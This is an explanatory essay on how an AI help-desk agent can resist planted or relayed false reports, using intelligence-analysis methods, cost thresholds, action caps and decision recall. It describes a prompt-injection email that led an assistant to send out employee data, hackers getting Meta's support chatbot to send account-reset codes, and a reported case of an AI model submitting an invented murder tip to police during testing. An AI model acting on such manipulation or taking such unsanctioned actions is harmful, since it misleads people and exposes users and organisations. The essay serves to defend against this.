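The Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies* describes a meeting where the psychologist Barbara Spellman asked the audience whether there had been weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. She then told them that their answers mattered less than how they knew.

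A help desk can build this question into its form. The engineer would choose between "I examined the server", "an automated alert" and "someone told me". An engineer who chose the last would then enter that person's name, employer and phone number, and whether the engineer had confirmed any of the information. Ukraine's eVorog chatbot already asks users whether they are the primary source.

This check relies on the engineer's honesty, because an honest engineer who has been deceived about the server will normally still describe the phone call truthfully.

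The earlier calculation about tickets can show how useful the answer might be. It used a 1% starting chance of a break-in, an 80% chance that an engineer would report a real one, a 1% chance of an honest mistake, and a 0.5% chance that an adversary had planted a false report. On those figures, one ticket raises the probability of a break-in to 35%. Now suppose that the 80% is made up of a 76% chance that the engineer finds the break-in personally and a 4% chance that an outsider tells the engineer about it. Suppose also that all the honest mistakes are the engineer's own and all the planted reports come from outsiders.

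- A ticket marked "I examined the server" has a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.01 = 76, which gives a probability of 43%.
- A ticket marked "someone told me" has a likelihood ratio of 0.04/0.005 = 8, which gives a probability of 7.5%.

Without the field, the agent would treat both tickets as 35% likely to be right. The numbers are invented, and a company whose suppliers often discover real break-ins would get a higher figure for the second kind of ticket. But the gap between the two figures is likely to be large wherever outsiders can easily reach staff and rarely have true warnings.

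Filling in the field takes the engineer a few seconds, although a long form may discourage people from reporting at all. The field fails when the adversary has staged something for the engineer to see. If the caller directs the engineer to a fake monitoring page, the engineer may honestly choose "I examined the server". The adversary would find it harder to get past a question about exactly what the engineer looked at and who suggested looking there.

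There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of an AI system that uses such a field or either grading system. Jhang's results on hearsay suggest only that most models would give the answer some weight.

### Checklists for deception

Grading starts from the assumption that most errors are innocent, so analysts who suspect an enemy of planning the error need different questions. *On Countering Strategic Deception* (Harris, 1973) found nothing in the public record to confirm that the United States had an organised way of detecting foreign deception. American analysts later adopted a checklist with four groups of questions, known by the acronyms MOM, POP, MOSES and EVE. Heuer and Randolph Pherson included it in their handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*.

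| Group | What analysts ask | Answers in the server case |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means (MOM) | Who would gain from deceiving us, and could they reach us? | A criminal or rival could gain from an outage, and anyone can phone a support engineer |
| Past opposition practices (POP) | Has this opponent deceived people before, and in this way? | Nobody knows who the caller is, though phone impersonation is common |
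| Manipulability of sources (MOSES) | Could the deceiver control or influence the source? Does the source have direct access to the information? | The caller supplied everything the engineer knows |
| Evaluation of evidence (EVE) | Does the critical evidence check out, all the way along the chain? Is anything missing? | The company's own monitoring raised no alarm |

The first two groups of questions add little here. Somebody could gain from almost any drastic action, so a possible motive is weak evidence of deception, and past practice is hard to assess for an unknown caller. The other two groups are much more useful. Heuer and Pherson remind analysts that a "subsource", the person behind the source, can matter more than the source. An engineer may be honest and have a record of accurate reports, but lack direct access to the information being passed on.

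Suspicion can also cause mistakes. Heuer pointed out in 1981 that once analysts assume deception, they can fit almost any evidence to it. The CIA had this problem with Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1964. Officers who believed Moscow had planted him could treat both his errors and his accurate information as part of the plan. The agency confined him for more than three years before concluding that his defection was genuine.

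People can also keep trusting a source despite clear signs that an adversary controls it. Heuer cites an episode from Masterman's book in which the British tried to expose one of their own double agents, hoping the contrast would make their other agents look more credible. The Germans would not believe that he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved. A checklist can prompt people to ask who controls a source, but they may still not accept the answer.

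Answering the questions properly might take an analyst an hour, which is reasonable before shutting down an important server but not for every ticket. A language model could answer them in seconds. However, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models sometimes rely on claims they correctly reject when asked about them, so the agent's permission to act would need to depend on the answers. No published 2025 or 2026 test seems to have measured whether this checklist helps an AI system detect planted reports.

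### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known remedy for fitting evidence to a favourite theory is the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH). The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and the evidence, then considers how well each item fits each explanation. The aim is to find evidence that counts against some explanations and not others. Even impressive evidence has no *diagnostic value* if it fits every explanation.

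| Evidence | Attackers control the server | A harmless fault looks like an attack | Someone wants the server shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted engineer filed the ticket | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The caller knew the supplier's products well | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The company's monitoring raised no alarm | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| The supplier has no record of the call | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits |

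The evidence in the first two rows probably persuaded the agent and the engineer, but it doesn't help tell the explanations apart. The evidence in the last row helps most, but the company will have it only if someone contacts the supplier. The analyst then asks how the conclusion would change if the most important evidence were false or planted.

The method depends on someone thinking of the third column, and Heuer noted that people are poor at coming up with a full set of explanations. He also reported that extra information generally makes analysts more confident but not more accurate, because they interpret it in terms of what they already believe. Gathering more evidence of the kind in the first two rows would have that effect.

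Experiments have given analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) little support. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked people to work out what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. ACH reduced participants' bias towards the explanation they already preferred, but only among those with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. Whitesmith (2019) also tested the method on an intelligence scenario and found no significant reduction in this bias.

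*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just been trained in ACH with colleagues who had not, using a task whose correct answer the researchers could calculate. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probability estimates were slightly less accurate. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

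None of these experiments measured whether ACH helps people detect a planted report, and no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether it helps an AI system do so. Averaging would not help if every analyst had read the same false ticket. The table is still an easy way to notice that a trusted engineer's name is not evidence against deception, but there is no good reason to treat its result as reliable.

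### Checks that reach past the intermediary

The remaining checks rely on evidence that doesn't depend on the engineer's judgement. The simplest is to call the supplier back on a number the company already has. This shows whether the supplier made the first call, and usually takes a few minutes, or several hours if the supplier's office is closed.

When a company calls to check a request, it must choose the phone number itself. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call that the fraudsters had arranged, on which they had faked the officer and several colleagues. This reassured the employee, who made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$26 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting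 head office.

A second check is to ask for the original material instead of a summary. In early 2002 the CIA received a foreign intelligence service's report on a supposed agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq, including what was said to be the text of the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency obtained copies of the underlying documents a year later and announced within weeks that they were not authentic. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. A summary would have omitted even obvious errors like this, though a better forger would have made fewer of them.

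Original material can also carry evidence of its origin. Many email systems attach a signature that identifies the domain a message came from. The help-desk software can often still verify that signature if the engineer attaches the supplier's email to the ticket as a file. If the engineer forwards it in the usual way, the new message normally carries only the signature of the engineer's own domain. A valid supplier signature would rule out an outsider who had imitated the supplier's address, but not one who had broken into the supplier's account.

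If the reader is an AI agent, the original should carry a low trust label, because it may contain instructions from the adversary.

The third check is to look for an observation that would be expensive for the adversary to fake. Suppose a planted report succeeds with probability *p*, gains the adversary *G* if it does, and costs *C* to prepare. It is worth planting only if *pG* > *C*. If the company never acts on a report without an observation that costs *F* to fake, the condition becomes *pG* > *C* + *F*. A $500 phone campaign with a 50% chance of gaining $20,000 is worth trying, but having to spend another $15,000 to fake the observation would make it lose money on average.

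The company needs to choose an observation that an outsider can't easily fake. An outsider can set off some network alarms just by sending suspicious-looking traffic to the server, so those alarms add little to *F*. An unexplained administrator account on the server would be better evidence, because an outsider would generally have to break in to create one, which would make the report of a break-in true.

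The following table applies some of these checks to the ticket marked "someone told me", which had a 7.5% chance of being right. As before, the server's logs show signs of a break-in 80% of the time if there is one and 5% of the time if there isn't. The table also assumes that the supplier would confirm 95% of true reports and 2% of planted ones. The 2% allows for cases where an adversary controls the supplier's phone or has deceived the supplier too.

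| Result of the check | Probability of a break-in |
|---|---|
| The engineer's login and signature are valid | 7.5% |
| The supplier confirms the report | 79% |
| The supplier denies the report | 0.4% |
| The logs show signs of a break-in | 56% |
| The logs show nothing | 1.7% |
| The supplier confirms and the logs show signs | 98% |

The login makes no difference because the engineer is genuine in either case. The 98% figure, like the earlier ones for tickets and logs, holds only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons.

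Even a real technician may be repeating someone else's story, so the company would need to ask how the technician knows. In Britain, College of Policing guidance similarly has staff check where information came from when they receive it, and whether other people already know it. The report may have passed through many people, and the earliest of them have no duty to answer a stranger's questions.

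No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give an AI agent a second-hand report from a sincere person and have it decide whether to contact the original source. The closest is LaunderBench, which tests whether research agents can trace citations back to a common origin. But those agents can read the documents in a citation chain, while the agent in the server case would have to discover that there had been a phone call and then find someone at the supplier to ask. ASPI showed that agents can ask sensible questions when a task lacks a detail they need. But the engineer's ticket contains everything the agent needs to carry out the shutdown, so the agent may see no reason to ask.

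## Limiting the harm a believed report can do

Some false reports will pass every check. The damage then depends on what the agent is able to do once it believes the ticket.

In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu argue that designers should plan for agents sometimes being fooled, because the most effective attacks on them increasingly resemble the tricks people use on each other. Their example is an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, which worked half the time in testing. It read like a routine follow-up about a staff restructuring, but it claimed that the assistant had full authority to retrieve employees' profiles and asked for an employee's details to be sent to an outside system.

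Filters for malicious text usually miss such emails, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Shadwell and Spânu therefore compare the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it gives the worker rules and uses software to limit how much each customer can get. A customer with a good enough story still gets some money, but the employer knows roughly how much it can lose.

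OpenAI decides where to put limits using *source-sink analysis*, a method from conventional software security. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For ChatGPT, the source is often a web page or email, and the sink is often the ability to send information to a third party. OpenAI's software tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send out something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells ChatGPT to find another way.

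In the server case, the sink is the shutdown command and the source is the engineer's ticket, which a designer could easily overlook if they count only outsiders' text as a source. OpenAI's safeguard wouldn't help, because a shutdown doesn't send out any secrets. The article also gives no figures for how often the safeguard works. The general argument still applies to relayed reports. For example, a refund limit holds whether a customer lies to the agent directly or to an honest colleague who passes the story on.

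### When a report is good enough to act on

Let *p* be the probability that a report is true. Acting on it gains *B* if it is true and costs *C* if it is false, compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 1 and *C* is 99, the agent should act only when the report is more than 99% likely to be true. If *B* and *C* are equal, anything above 50% is enough. The threshold therefore depends on the action, and the same ticket can justify a mild response but not a drastic one. The values of *B* and *C* below are invented.

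| Action | *B* | *C* | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the ticket to the front of the queue | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Block the server's outside connections for an hour | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Shut down an ordinary server | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Shut down a server that customers depend on | 4 | 20 | 83% |

In the earlier calculations, a ticket marked "someone told me" had a 7.5% chance of being right, which is enough only to move it up the queue. An ordinary ticket, at 35%, would justify blocking outside connections. If the supplier confirmed the second-hand report, its probability would rise to 79%, enough to justify shutting down an ordinary server. To shut down the server that customers depend on, the agent would also need logs showing signs of a break-in.

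The same reasoning gives the value of a check. Suppose that the agent would otherwise act, and that a check costs *k*, catches a share *v* of false reports and never rejects a true one. It is worth making when

(1 − *p*)*vC* > *k*

With *p* = 0.95, *v* = 0.9 and *C* = 100, the left side is 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5. Calling the supplier is therefore worthwhile if it takes 3 units of staff time, but not if it takes 5.

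Real checks also reject some true reports. If *B* is 20 and the check wrongly rejects 10% of true reports, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.9, which reduces the check's value to 2.6. Any harm that real attackers do while the agent waits for an answer reduces that value further.

### When the adversary chooses the case

The 95% and the cost of 100 are averages, but an adversary doesn't choose targets at random. Suppose a company has 100 servers. A false shutdown costs 10 for 99 of them and 9,010 for the last one, which runs all the company's warehouses. The average is 100, so a check seems to be worth 4.5, but it is worth 0.45 for each ordinary server and about 405 for the warehouse server. A manager who rejected a check costing 10 because it was "worth 4.5" would leave the warehouse server, the most attractive target, without it.

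The company's figure for *p* can mislead it in the same way. Suppose it receives ten reports a year about each server, and 95% of all reports are true. An adversary then gets honest engineers to file five false reports about the warehouse server. The share of true reports about that server falls from 95% to 63%, but the share across the company falls only to 94.5%, which nobody would notice.

The value of *v* probably falls too. The company will have measured how well its checks catch honest mistakes, but an adversary who knows about the call-back can arrange for someone to answer the supplier's phone, and may also wait for the busiest day of the year. A company can rarely estimate how likely a planted report is, but it can usually work out what losing the warehouse server would cost. It therefore makes more sense to base the checks for each action on what that action could cost than on an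 average.

### Caps, delays and second opinions

A cap limits how much the agent can do without a person. If the agent can isolate only two servers an hour, a caller who wants forty offline needs most of a day, and someone will probably notice. The cap doesn't help if the caller wants only one particular server offline, because that takes a single action.

A limit of $50 per customer does little to contain losses if one fraudster can open 1,000 accounts, so the company also needs a limit on the total. But an adversary can use up a total limit on purpose. If the agent can isolate only two servers, two false reports would leave it unable to isolate a third, which the adversary might then attack. When the agent reaches its limit, it should call a person instead of stopping.

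A delay helps only if someone might discover the lie in the meantime. Suppose the chance of discovery is 30% each hour, or 76% over four hours (1 − 0.7⁴). For a ticket with a 35% chance of being right, waiting four hours prevents on average 0.65 × 0.76, or about half, of the harm from a false shutdown. It also allows on average 35% of the damage that real attackers would do in that time. If the agent would otherwise act at once, the delay is worthwhile only if real attackers would do less than about 1.4 times as much damage in those four hours as a false shutdown would.

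Delays are therefore better suited to large payments than to break-ins, and unsuited to air raids. The agent also needs to tell people who would know if it were wrong, such as the team that runs the server, what it is about to do. If it waits without telling them, the 30% will be closer to zero.

A reversible first step, such as blocking outside connections, lowers *C* and so lowers the probability the agent needs before acting. But some consequences can remain after the step is reversed. Reconnecting a server takes a minute, but customers who gave up during the outage may not come back. An adversary who wanted only an hour's disruption would also have succeeded.

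A second approver adds protection if they have separate information. Suppose the agent misses 20% of planted reports and a duty manager, working from other evidence, also misses 20%. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only 4% get past both. If the manager reads only the agent's summary of the ticket, whatever deceived the agent will probably deceive the manager too, and the figure stays near 20%. The second agent in Project Vend was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same forged documents as the first. The company could instead show the duty manager the server's logs before the ticket.

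All these limits are weaker if the model applies them itself, because a false report can persuade it that a rule no longer holds. If the shutdown tool counts the servers and refuses the third one, a deceived model still can't shut down more than two. The tool should accept changes to its rules only from an administrator's account, not from a ticket. An adversary can still try to deceive the administrator, but would have to find and persuade another person, who may know the rules better than the engineer does.

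### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, hackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts because a check outside the model had failed. Meta, which owns Instagram, had an AI support chatbot for people locked out of their accounts. According to Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the hackers asked the chatbot to send a verification code for someone else's account to an email address they controlled, and it did. They could then reset the password. In effect, they falsely claimed that the address belonged to the account's owner, and they made this claim directly to the system rather than through a deceived person.

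*Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code. That code should have rejected any request whose email address didn't match the one on the account. Whittaker describes the hackers as tricking the chatbot. Both descriptions seem fair, since the chatbot accepted the request and the software behind it failed to block it. A more suspicious model might have refused some of the requests, but it would have been judging how plausible they sounded, which is harder and far less reliable than comparing two email addresses.

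The takeovers began around 17 April, and Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. It notified at least 20,225 people that their accounts had been compromised, an average of about 450 takeovers a day. A few hundred extra password resets a day might not stand out on a service as large as Instagram, but by Meta's account, no reset links should have gone to unfamiliar addresses. An alarm for any such link could have gone off on the first day.

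The hackers could read private messages in the accounts they entered, though Meta said it did not know what personal information they had looked at. They could not get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This protection did not depend on the email check, so it still worked when that check failed.

The missing comparison would also have stopped a relayed version of the attack, in which an impostor persuades an honest support worker to enter the new address. But it would have turned away real owners who had lost access to their old email. After the discovery, Meta disabled the tool, cancelled all existing reset links, and put a security check on the affected accounts. Cancelling every link was quick, but presumably legitimate users lost their links too.

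### Tracing and reversing decisions

An organisation needs to know which decisions a false report affected in order to reverse only those. When the CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting, US agencies had no electronic way to identify the decisions it had affected.

An organisation could build recall into an AI system in four steps:

1. The software gives every report a permanent number and records who sent it and, if known, who told them.
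2. Whenever the agent writes a summary, changes a setting or takes an action, the software records the numbers of the reports it had read.
3. When someone withdraws a report, the software follows these links forward, including through summaries to the decisions based on them.
4. A person or the agent makes each affected decision again without the report, and reverses it if the answer changes.

In the server case, the links might lead to the shutdown, a summary for the night shift, a block on another of the supplier's customers, and a note in the agent's memory that the supplier's products are insecure. The company would restart the server anyway. The other effects are easier to forget, and the note could influence the agent for months.

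For the last step, restarting the task without the report is safer than telling the model to disregard it. In the experiments where a calculator gave wrong answers, models often used answers they had correctly rejected moments before.

The second step can produce too many links. If the agent reads 200 tickets before each decision, every decision will be linked to all 200, even if only a few affected it. The company could ask the model which tickets mattered, but the model's explanation of its decision may be wrong. If the company has also trained a model on its tickets, deleting a ticket won't undo its effect on that model.

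Recall also cannot begin until someone discovers that the report was false, which can take months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police. No adversary or deceived person was involved. Anthropic had the model performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and one page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the website contained no description of the killer. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone.

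Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and made the incident public two days later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). If detectives had believed the tip, they could have spent 81 days following it up. The police said it had gone to spam and never reached the centre that would have vetted it, so they had no decisions to reverse.

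The police did not say why the tip went to spam, so the case is weak evidence that they can recognise invented tips. The model had left the name and contact fields empty. If that was the reason, the same filter could discard a tip from a real witness who is afraid to give a name.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. After the discovery, the company turned off internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and the other cases it describes had "minimal real-world impact". The original instructions could prevent only actions that someone had thought of, and only if the model followed them.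 Turning off access blocks all online actions, including a great deal of harmless browsing.

### What strict limits cost

Suppose that 95 out of 100 reports are true, and that a strict check catches 90% of the false ones but also rejects 20% of the true ones. It stops 4.5 false reports and loses 19 true ones. This is worthwhile only if acting on a false report does at least 4.2 times as much harm as acting on a true one does good. The check may therefore be worthwhile for reports that call for shutting down an important server, but it would not be for warnings about an approaching missile.

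The harm from strictness is also harder to see. People notice a needless shutdown the same morning and ask who approved it. If the agent ignores a true warning, the company may discover the break-in months later and never connect it to the ticket. A company that tightens its rules after every visible mistake will therefore tend to become too strict.

An honest engineer who has to fill in a long form and answer questions about every second-hand warning may stop passing on the uncertain ones. If the share of real break-ins that engineers report falls from 80% to 60%, the agent never receives a quarter of the true warnings it used to get, and better checks cannot recover them. Engineers would have more reason to keep reporting if they learned what happened to their reports and were not blamed when a caller deceived them.

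An adversary may even want the system to be strict. If a channel carries 100 reports a week, 95 of them true, and an adversary adds 900 false ones, the share of true reports falls to 9.5%. An agent that judged each report by the channel's recent record would be right on average, but under the thresholds above it would no longer even block outside connections. The adversary could then break in while the agent ignored accurate tickets about the break-in. False alarms worked in much the same way in the CIA's historical cases.

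Requiring a login stops most strangers from flooding a channel, as it did for Ukraine's eVorog. It would not stop a caller from phoning dozens of real engineers, though making those calls takes far more work. Scoring first-hand and second-hand reports separately would keep such a flood from discrediting what engineers have seen for themselves. The company could also have staff read a random sample of the reports the agent ignores.

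### Europe's trusted flaggers

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, also has to balance acting quickly on reports against the risk that they are false. It applies to organisations that report illegal posts, so it is not evidence about AI agents or deceived engineers, but a help desk could copy much of the arrangement.

National regulators designate some organisations as *trusted flaggers* for a particular kind of illegal content. By 6 November 2026 there were 90 of them in 22 countries, including child protection hotlines, consumer groups and anti-piracy firms (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*). An applicant must show that it has expertise, is independent of the platforms, and reports accurately and objectively, according to *Trusted flaggers* by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Once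 approved, it can send notices that platforms must handle first and without undue delay, but only within its area of expertise.

Platforms remain responsible for verifying whether content reported by trusted flaggers is illegal, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). Trusted flagger status therefore gets a notice reviewed sooner, which requires much less certainty that the notice is correct than acting on it would.

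The law also covers flaggers who become unreliable. A platform must tell the regulator that granted the status if it has information that a flagger has sent "a significant number" of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, under the text reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. If the regulator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status in the meantime, and it must hear the flagger's side before revoking that status. Flaggers also publish annual reports on their notices. In Ireland the status expires after a set period, and the regulator reviews it before granting it again, according to Coimisiún na Meán (2025).

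This works well against a careless organisation, which will make many mistakes, but an adversary may need only one mistake. A hotline with thousands of accurate notices could pass on a single planted complaint without endangering its status, and the main protection would be the platform's own check. An adversary could also send a hotline so many convincing false complaints that the regulator suspended it, which would slow its true notices until the investigation ended. The European Commission is preparing guidance on flaggers that misuse their status, which a deceived hotline has not done.

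People also disagree about who should have the status. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek it to report posts by people-smuggling networks. Jahangir reports that a coalition of 28 rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the proposed powers, arguing that they could undermine the law's safeguards against government overreach. A platform might find it harder to reject a notice from a public authority than one from a hotline, although it is supposed to verify both.

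The law lets the person who wrote a post challenge its removal through the platform's complaints system. That person didn't hear the false story from the hotline and has a strong reason to point out the mistake, and the platform can usually restore the post. A company could do something similar by telling the team that runs a server why the agent shut it down and which ticket the agent relied on.
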